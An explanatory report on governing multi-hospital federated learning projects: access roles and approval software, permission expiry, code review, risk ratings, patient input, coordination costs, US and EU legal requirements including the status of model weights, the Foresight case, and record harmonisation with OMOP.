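Committees make decisions, but software determines whether anyone can ignore them. NVIDIA FLARE, one of the two most active training engines, has four roles for its users. McWeeney (2026), in *A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance*, explains how a hospital should fill them (two of the co-authors work for NVIDIA):

- **Project Admin.** This person sets up the network and issues credentials. In the example it would be someone at the university.
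- **Org Admin.** Each hospital has one, who manages its site and protects its data.
- **Lead.** This is the researcher in charge of the model, here the head of A's team.
- **Member.** Members are other researchers on the project, with fewer privileges than the Lead.

Each hospital can adjust what a role may do on its own machines. McWeeney recommends giving each person only the access their job requires, and vetting the Project Admin and Org Admins closely when a project uses sensitive data.

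FLARE assigns roles to people, but hospitals approve individual projects and may accept a sepsis study while refusing a billing study from the same researcher. Garcia-Dias and colleagues reported that FLARE blocks forbidden requests while it runs, but they found no feature that lets each hospital approve or refuse a particular project.

FLIP, the platform their team develops, will start a job at a hospital only if that hospital has approved the project. When a researcher submits a project, an administrator at each hospital settles the decision in a meeting of its data access committee. Until September 2026, however, the software recorded that a hospital had approved a project but not who had approved it, and a person with authority over the whole hub could enter the approval. FLIP's training run in the UK and Thailand took place under those rules.

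The version released on 29 September 2026 closed the gap. Only someone with approval rights at a particular hospital can now approve for it, and the platform-wide administrator role does not include those rights. If a request names three hospitals and the person making it has rights at only two, FLIP rejects the whole request. The developers acknowledge one remaining weakness, which is that the hub gave the first approval rights to whoever was an administrator at the time of the upgrade. A hospital can revoke these rights, so Hospitals B and C should check the list of holders on the first day.

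### Permissions that expire

An approval can also run out. Ethics boards approve a study for a fixed period, and a hospital that keeps training after that date is processing patient records without permission, even though no record leaves the building. Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues (2026), in *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research*, designed a system called FLA³ to catch this automatically. Before each round, the server asks a separate program whether each hospital may still take part. For hospital $n$, action $a$ (training or evaluation), study $s$ and time $t$, the answer is yes only if three conditions all hold:

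$$\text{allow} = \big(t < \text{end}(s)\big) \wedge \big(n \in \text{members}(s),\ t < \text{end}(n, s)\big) \wedge \big(\text{role}(n)\ \text{permits}\ a\big)$$

A hospital may take an action in a study only if the study has not expired, the hospital belongs to the study, the hospital's own approval has not expired, and its role covers the action. A "participant" may train and evaluate, while an "observer" may only evaluate. Hospital D would be an observer. If any required information is missing, the action is not allowed.

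Suppose hospital C's approval ends on 30 June, halfway through training. From 1 July the server leaves C out, and the remaining shares in the average change from 53% for A and 33% for B to 62% and 38%. Without the check, C's updates would keep arriving, and the four hospitals might have to discard the whole study. (C's earlier contributions remain in the weights either way.)

Zhang and colleagues tested the rules with 47 requests. They used 28 to check the basic policies, and in the other 19 they tried to get around the rules with missing, malformed or duplicated information. The program gave the expected answer every time. The team installed FLA³ at five institutions in the UK, the Netherlands, India and The Gambia, but full live training was still pending approval when they wrote the paper.

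The public code does much less than this, so a hospital that downloaded it would not get the protection described in the paper. Garcia-Dias and colleagues found that it checks permission on one type of call and then accepts every submission that follows. When it requests a decision, it replaces the name of the training run with a fixed piece of text. The 47 tests could not have revealed either fault, because they sent requests straight to the program that makes decisions and never tested whether the server calls it. Garcia-Dias and colleagues build a competing platform, but anyone can check their findings against the code. They also point out that a recorded seminar shows an FLA³ web interface that is absent from the public code, so the consortium may have a fuller version.

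### Whether developers may run their own code

A's team will want to change its training code often, and hospitals B and C will want to know what code is running alongside their patients' records. Both wishes are reasonable. FLARE's "bring your own code" setting lets a Lead send custom code to every site, and McWeeney expects it to cause arguments.

The Lead is responsible for the model's accuracy and fairness, and has to be able to fix it. If the setting is off, an administrator at each hospital must install every change. Even a one-line correction then takes up three people's time, and the hospitals train with different versions until all three have installed it.

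The Org Admins are responsible for the data. Code that can train on records can also read them, and an administrator at hospital B has no quick way to tell whether a new version copies something it shouldn't. The developer also takes a risk, because an intruder at hospital B could copy confidential code, or alter it so that it damages the model or extracts data.

Other systems offer compromises. In Fed-BioMed, each hospital can inspect and approve the researcher's training plan before it runs, though this feature is off by default. In vantage6, which runs analyses at sites that keep their own data, a hospital can restrict its node to a list of permitted algorithms. Hospitals A to D could review the code once, store a digital fingerprint of it and have each node refuse any code that doesn't match. A's team could still change numerical settings, such as the number of passes over the data, within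 agreed limits, but any change to the code would need a new review. This would delay some fixes by days, which seems acceptable when training already depends on several hospitals' schedules.

### Matching the review to the risk

A small hospital can't review every project so closely. McWeeney and colleagues at Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), with co-authors at NVIDIA, propose a matrix that rates the data and the model separately. The hospital's AI governance committee and its chief information security officer assign the ratings together.

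Data is high-risk if it includes identifiable health information, genomes or information on rare conditions, and low-risk if it is aggregated or synthetic. A model is high-risk if it is large enough to memorise patient data, such as a language model, or if it directly affects care. Linear models, decision trees and models for research or administration count as low-risk.

| Data risk | Model risk | Review of the model | Security measures |
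|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Suitability, performance across sites, bias, memorisation, resistance to attack | Vetted administrators, access by role, and encrypted updates, differential privacy or both |
| High | Low | Memorisation, resistance to attack | Vetted administrators, access by role |
| Low | High | Suitability, performance across sites, bias, resistance to attack | Access by role, with extra scrutiny of Leads and Org Admins |
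| Low | Low | Expedited | Access by role |

In the first of the Oregon group's two cases, several academic hospitals train a model built from many small decision trees on de-identified clinical data, for research only. Both ratings are low, so the project gets an expedited review. If the hospitals add genomic data, the data rating may rise to high, depending on local and national policy. They would then have to show that the model does not memorise patients' data and can resist attacks, and document who holds each role and why that person is qualified.

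In the second case, the hospitals train a large language model on health records that include genomic data, and doctors will use the model to make decisions. Both ratings are high, so the project needs every check in the top row, including the privacy techniques, which can slow training or reduce accuracy.

The model at hospitals A to D might be a set of decision trees, which is low-risk by complexity, but its alarms will affect patient care, which is high-risk by use. The matrix combines the two ratings into one but has no rule for when they differ. Taking the higher rating seems safest, since a simple model can still miss sick patients. The Oregon group offers the matrix as an illustration and has not validated it, so the hospitals are free to add such a rule.

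They also have to decide whose rating counts, because four committees could give the same project four different ratings. For a consortium, McWeeney suggests one central review led by the hospital with the most mature AI governance. That would save work, but here that hospital is probably A, whose team wrote the code. Hospital B could lead the review instead, or the university could hire an outside reviewer, with each hospital keeping its right to refuse.

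### What part patients have

Little has been published on these questions. Rebekah Eden of the University of Queensland and colleagues reviewed 39 studies in 2025 and found only seven that specifically addressed the governance of federated learning in health care. Most of the others dealt with conventional machine learning. The team concluded that hospitals would need closer coordination, better training for the staff who look after data at each site, and more complex contracts, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals critical governance gaps in healthcare's AI revolution* (2025).

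*Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics* (Mir, Abbas and Lee, 2026) reviewed 38 studies from 2020 to 2024, of which 16 discussed governance. The review selected studies that discuss ethics, so the proportion discussing governance is probably lower across the whole field. Of the 16, 12 covered privacy procedures, nine mentioned ethics review and seven mentioned the need for an oversight body. Only two explicitly addressed patient representation.

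The exact numbers in this review are unreliable. Mir and colleagues say in one place that they read 268 articles in full and in another that they read 302, and only 268 fits their other figures. They also write that 25% of studies included some form of patient input, which is hard to reconcile with the count of two. But the low count for oversight agrees with Eden's review, and the Cancer AI Alliance said its governing committee was made up of representatives from cancer centres.

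Patients therefore influence these projects mostly indirectly, through ethics boards and data access committees that act on their behalf. They don't need to vote on firewall settings or training code, but they have a stronger claim to a say in which projects may use their records, whether a company may receive the model weights, and how much accuracy to give up for privacy, because these decisions involve values. Mir and colleagues found that researchers usually took their privacy settings from earlier papers or their own experiments and rarely asked patients. Hospitals A to D could reserve seats for patients both on each hospital's data access committee and on the joint body that decides who receives the weights. Patients who sat only on the joint body would have a say only after each hospital had approved the project.

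Mir and colleagues also found it unclear who is responsible when a federated model injures a patient. It could be the hospitals that supplied data, the developer, the coordinator or the hospital that used the model. The division of authority above records who made each decision, but it doesn't settle who is legally responsible, since the hospitals may be jointly responsible.

### What coordination costs

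All these approvals take time, as one federated network has reported. Nine institutions in Finland, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Estonia built the network on FLARE from 2022 to 2025 to train language models in several languages that could find medical implants and drug side effects in doctors' notes. Peltonen and Chomutare (2026), in *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth*, argue from that experience that people caused more difficulty than algorithms did.

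Configuring firewalls took weeks, but agreeing on a common model and a code of conduct took months because the institutions wanted a formal way to manage risk and liability before they would trust one another. The partners also understood basic terms differently. Data scientists took "differential privacy" to mean a mathematical limit, but the term made clinicians think of patient confidentiality and lawyers think of an article in European data protection law. The partners had no shared meaning for "data quality" either. Every technical choice required negotiation among several partners, and every update to the model needed a security review.

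Peltonen and Chomutare conclude that most of a project's budget should go to coordination, governance and explaining each discipline to the others. They don't publish a breakdown of their own spending, so this is their judgement as experienced participants. Their view fits the experience of FLIP's developers, who found that preparing a hospital took far more work than running a project there.

One proposal has three tiers of partners, so that institutions can take part without having every kind of expertise. Full partners have the technical, clinical, legal and ethical expertise to contribute to everything. Contributing partners have some of it and take on selected tasks with help. Specialist partners supply one thing, such as a dataset or computing infrastructure. In the example, hospital A is a full partner, hospital D is a contributing partner that runs tests, and the university is a specialist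 partner that runs the hub. The risk is that partners who do less work end up with less authority. Hospital D does less than A, but it has just as much at stake in what happens to its patients' records, so it should keep its veto over their use and its equal vote on new members.

Peltonen and Chomutare also warn that federated learning may widen inequality between institutions. Each site needs its own hardware and staff to run and debug jobs. In their network, several teams had to coordinate to do what one engineer could do in a centralised system. Rich hospitals can afford this and may then shape the models around their own priorities.

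They still prefer federation, arguing that centralised databases carry greater privacy risks, create a single point of failure and discourage some institutions from joining. They add that centralisation often worsens governance gaps, coordination costs and mistrust. The claim about costs is hard to reconcile with their own example of the single engineer, unless centralisation saves engineering time but lengthens negotiations because each hospital has to give up more. That is plausible, and hospital C's board refused to pool its records for much the same reason. But the Nordic and Baltic partners never built a centralised version, so they could not compare the two approaches.

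There is some evidence that weaker sites benefit once they join. Zhang and colleagues divided records from a British blood-donation trial among its 25 donor centres and simulated federated training to predict iron deficiency. The federated model did better than the local model at 24 of the 25 centres, and the centres with the worst local models gained the most. Part of that pattern is statistical, since a centre whose local model scored badly by chance will tend to improve anyway. The simulation also left out the costs of hardware, staff and legal work, which Peltonen and Chomutare expect to be the source of the inequality. A hospital that can't afford to join doesn't benefit unless the members let it use the model.

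## Getting legal permission to use the records

A hospital can approve a project only if the law lets it use its patients' records for that project. Federated learning still requires this permission. Hospital B's patients provided their information so that B could treat them. Training a model for other hospitals is a new purpose, even if the records never leave B's servers. The model updates that B sends out may also contain personal information.

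*The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning* (Jacquemin, 2026) concludes that under European law, federated learning spreads legal duties across more institutions without removing them. United States rules are very different, but the same is broadly true there.

### HIPAA and ethics review in the United States

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, covers most hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle records for them. A hospital may use records to treat patients and to improve its own care without asking the patients' permission. Research needs a separate justification, and a model intended for hospital E will usually count as research because it should produce knowledge that others can use. A researcher may look through records to plan a study, as long as nothing identifiable leaves the hospital. For the study itself, the hospitals have four main options.

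**De-identification** takes a record outside HIPAA. Under the "safe harbor" method, the hospital deletes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers, most of the postcode and every date more precise than a year. It must also not know that what remains could identify someone. Alternatively, a qualified expert can certify that the risk of identification is very small, which often lets the hospital keep more detail. Safe harbor's limit on dates makes it awkward for predicting a complication. Hospital B could replace dates with hours since admission, but nobody could then check whether complications fell after the surgeons changed their technique in March.

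**A limited data set** leaves out names, street addresses and other direct identifiers but keeps dates, ages, towns and full postcodes. HIPAA still protects it, and anyone who receives it must sign a data use agreement promising to use the data only for the stated purpose, protect it, report misuse and not try to identify or contact patients. This is probably the best option for the four hospitals. Each can prepare one on its own node, and hospital A's team can sign separate agreements with B, C and D, since its code will read their records.

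**Authorisation** means written permission from each patient. The hospitals could ask future patients, but they could not easily reach everyone from 80,000 past admissions. Some have died, and those who replied would probably differ medically from those who didn't.

**A waiver** lets the hospitals use the records without patients' authorisation. An ethics board or privacy board can grant one if the privacy risk is minimal and the research would be impracticable both without the waiver and without the identifiable information. A waiver would suit a model that reads doctors' notes, because names appear mid-sentence and software cannot reliably remove them all.

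HIPAA has no special category for model weights, so how it treats an update depends on whether the update could identify a patient. The cautious course is to name the university's hub in the data use agreements as a recipient of updates. An expert should then assess the finished weights before hospital E gets them.

Ethics review is a separate requirement. US institutions taking part in the same federally funded study must generally rely on a single ethics board. Hospital B's board might review the study while A, C and D sign agreements to accept its decision. One board can also grant a HIPAA waiver that all four hospitals rely on. Some studies of existing records are exempt from full review. The single-board rule doesn't apply to privately funded projects, although many hospitals follow it anyway. Each hospital's data access committee still has to agree, because an ethics board can approve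 a study but can't make a hospital take part.

### The Justice Department's rule on bulk data

A hospital that complies with HIPAA can still break the US Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, 28 CFR Part 202, a national security regulation that took effect in April 2025. Further duties on audits and compliance programmes followed in October. The rule restricts access to Americans' data by six "countries of concern" (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela), by companies at least half owned from those countries, and by people who mainly live there. It therefore covers a contractor living in Shanghai, but does not cover a Chinese citizen living in Boston merely because of nationality.

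Part 202 applies to health data on more than 10,000 US persons, counted over 12 months, and to human genomic data on more than 100. Hospital A, with 40,000 admissions, probably exceeds the health threshold, while Hospital D, with 5,000, can't reach it alone. De-identified data still counts, so a file that HIPAA no longer covers can fall under Part 202.

The Justice Department bans some transactions, such as selling bulk health data to a covered company. It allows others, including employment and vendor contracts, if the US party follows federal security requirements. If the university hired a Shanghai contractor to maintain the nodes, the university would need to meet those requirements before the contractor could access any records. The rule exempts some clinical investigations and work done under federal grants, so here too the source of funding affects whether the rule applies.

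Model weights can also fall under the rule. The Justice Department gives the example of a chatbot that can reproduce the sensitive health data used to train it. The rule forbids a US company from knowingly licensing the chatbot to covered persons, because that gives them access to the data. A company that sells data to buyers in other foreign countries must prohibit them by contract from reselling it to a country of concern.

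### Legal basis and controllers under the GDPR

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person and generally bans processing health data. A hospital therefore needs both a legal basis for using the records and an exception to the ban. For a public hospital, the basis is often a task in the public interest. The exception may be patients' explicit consent or scientific research under a national or EU law with suitable safeguards. The GDPR treats research as compatible with the purpose for which a hospital first collected its records, but national research laws differ, so a justification accepted in one country may be rejected in another.

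The GDPR also assigns responsibility according to who makes decisions. A controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor follows a controller's documented instructions. Institutions that make those decisions together are joint controllers. Jacquemin describes how these roles usually fall in federated learning, and stresses that lawyers have to assess each case because the technical design does not settle the matter. If all the participants in the example were in the EU, the likely result would be:

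| Participant | Likely role | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals A to D | Joint controllers | They agree on the purpose and each supplies records |
| University running the hub | Processor or joint controller | It depends on whether it only follows instructions or helps decide what to train |
| Outside company developing the model | Joint controller or processor | It depends on whether it helps decide the purpose and which data to use |
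| Cloud provider | Processor | It supplies computing under contract |

The university could be a joint controller without ever seeing a patient record. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in 2018, in a case about Facebook pages, that joint controllers need not all have access to the data. Joint controllers must agree who will inform patients about the project and who will answer their requests. Whatever they agree, a patient can exercise their rights against any joint controller, so hospital B may have to deal with a complaint about a decision made mostly by hospital A.

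The hospitals will also almost certainly need a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks and the planned measures to reduce them. Jacquemin expects the full range of GDPR duties, including these assessments, to apply to most federated projects on health data.

### The European Health Data Space

Carinci, Fava and colleagues (2026), in *Federated analytics for non-communicable disease surveillance in the European health data space*, report that administrative and political obstacles and incompatible institutional rules still hamper the movement of health data between countries. The European Health Data Space, which the EU created through Regulation 2025/327, should make access simpler. At present, a developer who wants records from ten hospitals negotiates with all ten. Under the new system, the developer will apply to a health data access body, a public body in each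 member state that can require hospitals to supply data. An application will work like this:

1. The developer states what data it needs and why. Training and testing medical algorithms is an accepted purpose. Marketing and setting a person's insurance premium are not.
2. The access body has three months to decide on a complete application and can extend this by another three. If it agrees, it issues a data permit that specifies the data, the purpose and the duration, up to ten years.
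3. The hospitals supply the records, normally within three months. The access body makes them available in a secure processing environment, a controlled workspace much like the Mayo Clinic's. The records are anonymous unless the developer shows that it needs pseudonymised ones, in which codes replace names.
4. The developer trains or tests the model there and may take out only non-personal data.

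Patients can opt out without giving a reason and can change their minds later. Opting out does not remove their records from projects that already have a permit, and member states can create exceptions for some public-interest uses.

The regulation came into force on 26 March 2025, but as adopted, its main rules on research access apply only from 26 March 2029 for most kinds of data, including ordinary medical records, and from 26 March 2031 for genomic and clinical trial data. A consortium starting now therefore needs direct agreements between hospitals, which the regulation still allows. The new system may also allow federated work, since Jacquemin reports that the EU is testing a federated model for it.

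### Whether model weights are personal data

A developer may take only non-personal data out of a secure processing environment, so whether anyone can use a model trained there could depend on whether its weights count as personal data. Lawyers disagree about this. *Federated Machine Learning, Privacy-Enhancing Technologies, and Data Protection Laws in Medical Research* (Brauneck, 2023) reviewed 56 publications and found two opposing views on the updates that hospitals send. One is that the updates are anonymous, because the coordinator never sees the records and training removes the link to individuals. The other is that they are personal data, because an attacker may be able to recover patient information from them.

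Brauneck concluded that hospitals' updates are personal data and that the combined model probably is too. Only six of the 56 publications in that review, which covered work up to early 2022, connected the legal and technical sides. But Jacquemin describes the combined model's status as considerably less certain than that of the updates. This difference makes sense because each update reflects a single hospital's patients, while the combined model mixes patients from all the hospitals.

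The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous (Opinion 28/2024). A model qualifies as anonymous only if the chance of extracting a training subject's personal data from it and the chance of obtaining such data through queries are both insignificant. Developers have to consider all the means that they or anyone else could reasonably use. A hospital that claims its model is anonymous needs documentation to support the claim.

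In September 2025 the Court of Justice held in EDPS v SRB that coded data is not necessarily personal data for every recipient. That depends on whether the recipient could reasonably identify the people. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. It replaced the writers' names with codes and passed the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key. But the agency could identify the writers, so when it collected their comments, it had to tell them that Deloitte might receive them.

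The Court did not rule on AI models, and weights differ from coded comments because no key links them to patients. If the same reasoning applies, the weights could be personal data for hospital C but anonymous for hospital E. C would still have to tell its patients about the possible recipients of the weights. Whether the weights are anonymous for E would depend on what else E knows. A hospital in the same city may have treated some of the same patients, so it could recognise them more easily than a software company abroad could.

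The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would write a version of this approach into the GDPR. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not reasonably identify the person, even if someone else could. In February 2026 the Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, the regulator for EU institutions, urged lawmakers to reject the change because it would narrow the concept of personal data. The European Parliament and the Council must agree to the proposal before it becomes law, and hospitals should not design a project around it until it does.

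For hospital E, the three possible answers have quite different consequences, assuming all the hospitals are in the EU:

| Status of the weights | What the developing hospitals must do | What hospital E must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous for everyone | Keep evidence that extraction is very unlikely | Nothing under the GDPR for the weights themselves |
| Personal for the developing hospitals but not for E | Have a legal basis for sending them and tell patients about such recipients | Avoid acquiring the means to identify patients |
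| Personal for E as well | The same, and agree on each side's duties | Have its own legal basis, secure the weights and handle patients' requests |

In every case, E needs a legal basis for using the model on its own patients. If E cannot lawfully receive the model's weights, it could send its patients' data to a server at hospital A and get predictions back. A would then be handling E's records, so the two hospitals would need a contract covering this.

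Hospital E should also ask how the others trained the model. According to the Board's opinion, an organisation that deploys a model should make appropriate checks on whether the model's developer processed personal data unlawfully. If the weights are truly anonymous, an earlier breach of the GDPR does not by itself make later use of the model unlawful under the GDPR, but the hospitals that developed the model remain responsible for the breach.

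Whether a model passes the Board's test depends heavily on its type. A formula with 50 coefficients, fitted to 75,000 admissions, would probably pass. A large language model trained on doctors' notes would be less likely to pass, and a nearest-neighbour model would fail if its training records were identifiable, because it works by storing them. The hospitals should therefore consider the legal status of the weights before choosing a design. Jacquemin adds that even an anonymous model can cause harm, for example by helping someone discriminate against a group of patients. An agreement with E should therefore limit how E may use the model, whatever the weights' legal status.

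### The Foresight case

Researchers in England kept the records and the model in one secure place but still had serious problems over permission. The model, Foresight, predicts the next event in a patient's medical history, much as a language model predicts the next word. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it on de-identified records of about 57 million people. The data included more than 10 billion events from November 2018 to December 2023. Amazon and Databricks provided computing power but had no access to the records or the model.

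The researchers announced the national pilot in May 2025. Representatives of family doctors (GPs) then objected that it used GP records NHS England had collected for Covid research. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reports that the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) had not known about this. GPs are controllers of their patients' records, and RCGP (2025) wanted to be sure nobody was using the data beyond its permitted scope. A joint committee of the two bodies asked NHS England to pause the project and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK privacy regulator.

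NHS England agreed to the pause, and its data protection office began a review. NHS England had also told the research team not to start any new projects under the same data sharing agreement, according to its *AGD minutes 5th June 2025* (2025).

The dispute was largely about whether an old approval covered a new project. NHS England had an agreement with a consortium of universities to study Covid and heart disease, and Foresight was one of many projects under it. *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint by the privacy campaign group medConfidential, cites minutes from 2024 showing that a professional advisory group had discussed the agreement in June 2020 and July 2021. Foresight began in 2023, and medConfidential found no sign in the published minutes that the group had considered it. NHS England, in its case study, describes the approval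 process as rigorous and says that members of the public helped approve the research.

medConfidential also argued that the records were still personal data. If a woman has had three children, the dates of the births are probably unique to her, and anyone who knows them could find the rest of her history. NHS England's director of data access, Michael Chapman, accepted part of this concern. ZME Science quotes him as saying that nobody could be completely certain that a person couldn't be spotted in such rich data.

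These remain one group's allegations. The ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) shows that the regulator withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England when someone requested it. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) reports that the project is still paused, that nobody has submitted it for approval and that the investigation report does not seem to be public. The researchers have since released a preprint, but medConfidential says it contains no results from the secure environment, because the team had not asked for any to be checked before the pause.

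Hospitals A to D could easily repeat the mistake. Suppose hospital C's board approves an agreement allowing "research to improve surgical safety" for the complication model, and two years later hospital A's team uses the same agreement to train a language model on doctors' notes. Each agreement should name the model, its purpose and who may receive the weights, so that anything else needs new approval.

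### The order of approvals

Suppose first that all four hospitals are in one US state. They could proceed as follows:

1. **Write down the purpose.** The hospitals name the complication, the records they need and everyone who may receive the model, including E.
2. **Get ethics review.** The chosen board confirms whether the study is exempt. If it isn't, the board reviews it and the other hospitals agree to rely on its decision.
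3. **Choose a HIPAA option.** Each hospital prepares a limited data set, and A's team and the university sign data use agreements. If the model will read doctors' notes, the hospitals ask for a waiver instead. Their lawyers also check state law and the separate federal rules on addiction treatment records.
4. **Check the suppliers.** Any company that handles identifiable records for a hospital signs a HIPAA contract. The university checks whether foreign owners, staff or contractors bring the project under Part 202.
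5. **Approve the project locally.** Each hospital's data access committee gives its decision. A, B and C start training, and D tests the finished model.
6. **Clear the weights for release.** An expert assesses whether they could identify patients, and all four hospitals decide whether to send them to E.

Now suppose hospital D is in the EU. A, B and C follow the same steps, but a US ethics board cannot approve the work at D, so D needs its own review under national law. D also has to do the following before it tests the model:

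1. **Settle the roles.** D, its partners and the university decide who is a controller and sign an agreement on their duties.
2. **Establish a legal basis.** D identifies its basis under the GDPR and the exception that lets it use health data, completes an impact assessment and tells its patients about the project.
3. **Receive the model.** If the weights could reveal American patients' information, A, B and C need HIPAA permission to send them to D. They should also forbid D to pass them to a country of concern. Part 202 may not require this for a non-commercial research exchange, but the clause costs little.
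4. **Return only scores.** D's staff run the test and check that no result describes a very small group of patients. If the results are anonymous, D can send them to the United States without the GDPR's safeguards for international transfers.

If D later joined the training, the last step would become much harder. Its updates might be personal data, so it would need a lawful way to send them to the university's hub. An EU-US agreement allows such transfers to certified American organisations, but many universities are not eligible to join. D would probably have to use the European Commission's standard contract clauses and assess whether US law undermines them. The hospitals could instead move the hub to the EU, but it would still have to send the combined weights back to A, B and C after every round.

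## Making records and labels comparable across hospitals

Even when hospitals have permission to use their records, the records may not be comparable. Hospital A reports creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, in milligrams per decilitre, and hospital C reports it in micromoles per litre. Hospital B records the time of a blood test as when a nurse takes the sample, and hospital D records it as when the laboratory reports the result. A model trained on these records unchanged would treat such differences as differences between patients. Each hospital therefore has to remove them on its own machines before training, a step researchers call harmonisation.

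### Writing the definitions

The four hospitals begin with a definition precise enough for a programmer at any of them to follow. In the example, the patients are adults who stayed in hospital for more than 24 hours. The predictors are age, sex, earlier diagnoses, and the vital signs and blood tests available by hour 24. The outcome is whether the complication starts between hour 24 and discharge.

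Every hospital has to convert each extra predictor, so a short list saves work, and it may reduce accuracy only slightly. Fridgeirsson and Reps, in *Feasibility of Fully Data-Driven Federated Learning on Large Observational Health Data*, divided a Dutch patient database into five simulated sites and predicted dementia, lung cancer and readmission. When they replaced the full list of the past year's diagnoses with 63 chosen predictors, federated training ran much faster and AUROC barely changed. But all five sites came from one database, so the test didn't measure how much conversion work a short list saves.

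### OMOP, FHIR and DICOM

The hospitals then choose a format to convert their records into. Three standards dominate, and they do different jobs:

| Standard | What it standardises | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| OMOP (Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership) | The tables of a research database and the codes inside them | Running one analysis at many hospitals |
| FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) | Packages of data, such as a patient, a hospital stay or a test result | Passing records between hospital systems |
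| DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine) | Image files, with the scanner settings attached | Storing and sending scans |

OMOP is a common data model, an agreed structure and vocabulary into which each hospital converts its records. It takes most of its codes from existing vocabularies, such as SNOMED CT for diagnoses and findings and LOINC for laboratory tests. Once the records are in OMOP, a developer can write one program that runs at every site. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Model Predicting Bipolar Transition in Patients With Depression* describes a Korean project that did this at four teaching hospitals and used a fifth for external validation.

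OMOP is the usual choice in published research. von Gerich, Chomutare and colleagues (2025), in *A rapid review on the application of common data models in healthcare*, found that 43 of 69 studies used it. They searched for the phrase "common data model", which is part of OMOP's full name, so they probably undercounted studies that used FHIR.

Platform developers choose between OMOP and FHIR for practical reasons. Mullie, Afilalo and colleagues (2023), in *CODA*, chose FHIR for their Québec platform because they found that converting records to OMOP lost detail. Garcia-Dias and colleagues chose OMOP for FLIP because an imaging extension lets one query select patients by both diagnosis and scanner settings, and because their sites had already converted their records. Both platforms keep the images in DICOM. OMOP is the better choice for hospitals A to D because they want to run one fixed analysis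 on past admissions. FHIR would suit them better if they wanted to feed live records to a model at the bedside.

### Converting codes, units and times

In the best-documented conversion for federated learning, nine long-running Dutch studies of ageing and dementia, with more than 40,000 participants, moved their data to OMOP. *Data harmonization and federated learning for multi-cohort dementia research* (Mateus, Moonen and colleagues, 2024) describes the process, which used two files. In one, the consortium listed every variable it wanted, with its unit, permitted values and place in OMOP. In the other, a researcher at each study matched local column names and categories to that list and noted any unit conversions. A program then read both files and filled a local database at each study.

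This division meant local staff did not need to master OMOP and the programmers did not need to see the data. The programmers developed the tool on artificial records, tried it at three of the studies and then applied it to all nine.

Finding standard codes caused the most trouble. Only 62 of the 201 variables the consortium wanted had a standard SNOMED term, so the team had to create terms for the other 139. Among cognitive screening tests, 71 of 72 variables had no standard term. Invented terms work within a consortium, but an outside hospital that also uses OMOP won't recognise them.

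OMOP also has no simple way to record that a patient does not have a disease, which differs from having no information about it. The team put these findings in a separate table with a code for "absence of". The team found no good place to record why data were missing, and left those reasons out.

Mateus and colleagues checked the conversion by comparing 22 variables for 3,807 participants in one study before and after. The summary statistics matched exactly, and all 74,894 expected entries were present. This shows that the program copied the data faithfully, but a check of this kind can't establish whether "low education" means the same thing in two studies.

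Units are easier to reconcile, provided hospitals record them. One milligram per decilitre of creatinine equals 88.4 micromoles per litre, so hospital C divides its values by 88.4 to convert them to milligrams per decilitre.

Choosing which recorded time to use takes more thought. Suppose a nurse at hospital B takes blood at hour 23 and the laboratory reports the result at hour 25. If B uses the sampling time, the model learns from a result that no doctor would have had at hour 24, so the model will look better in testing than it can be in use. The hospitals should therefore use the reporting time for predictors. They should use the sampling time for the outcome because it is closer to when the complication began.

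This work is slow. According to Mateus (2024), the Dutch consortium planned its system in 2021 and began its first model training in 2023–2024. Harmonisation also can't supply measurements that were never taken, so a later paper, *Multi-Cohort Federated Learning Shows Synergy in Mortality Prediction*, used only the three of the nine studies that had the required brain scans and blood samples.

### Counting patients without releasing records

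With the records in a common format, A's team can ask how many cases each hospital has without seeing any of them. It sends the same query to every node:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT visit_occurrence_id)
FROM condition_occurrence
WHERE condition_concept_id = 12345;
```

Here 12345 stands for the agreed code for the complication. Each node runs the query on its own database and returns one number. In FLIP, a researcher can adjust the query until the counts look right before asking the hospitals to approve the project.

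Each node withholds counts below its hospital's minimum. Otherwise, if hospital D reported one case among women over 95, anyone who knew that a woman of that age was a patient there might work out her diagnosis. In CODA, each hospital enforces a minimum group size, and before loading any data it masks characteristics shared by fewer than five people.

Hiding only the small number may not be enough. Suppose D releases its total of 50 cases along with a breakdown by age:

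| Age | Actual count | Only counts under 5 hidden | Second group hidden too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| 65–79 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| 80–89 | 8 | 8 | Hidden |
| 90 and over | 3 | Hidden | Hidden |

In the third column, anyone can subtract the other groups from 50 to find the hidden count of 3. If the 80–89 count is hidden too, readers can work out only that the two oldest groups total 11. These rules affect small hospitals the most, because more of their groups fall below the minimum.

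### One outcome with two definitions

The query returns counts of 800, 500, 100 and 50 for hospitals A to D. The recorded complication rate is 2% at A and B but 1% at C and D. A and B identified the complication from a laboratory value, while C and D used billing codes, which miss half the cases, so the lower rate does not show that C and D have healthier patients. All four hospitals stored the result under the same OMOP code, so the query treated the results as equivalent.

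| Hospital | Admissions | True cases | Recorded cases | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40,000 | 800 | 800 | 2% |
| B | 25,000 | 500 | 500 | 2% |
| C | 10,000 | 200 | 100 | 1% |
| D | 5,000 | 100 | 50 | 1% |

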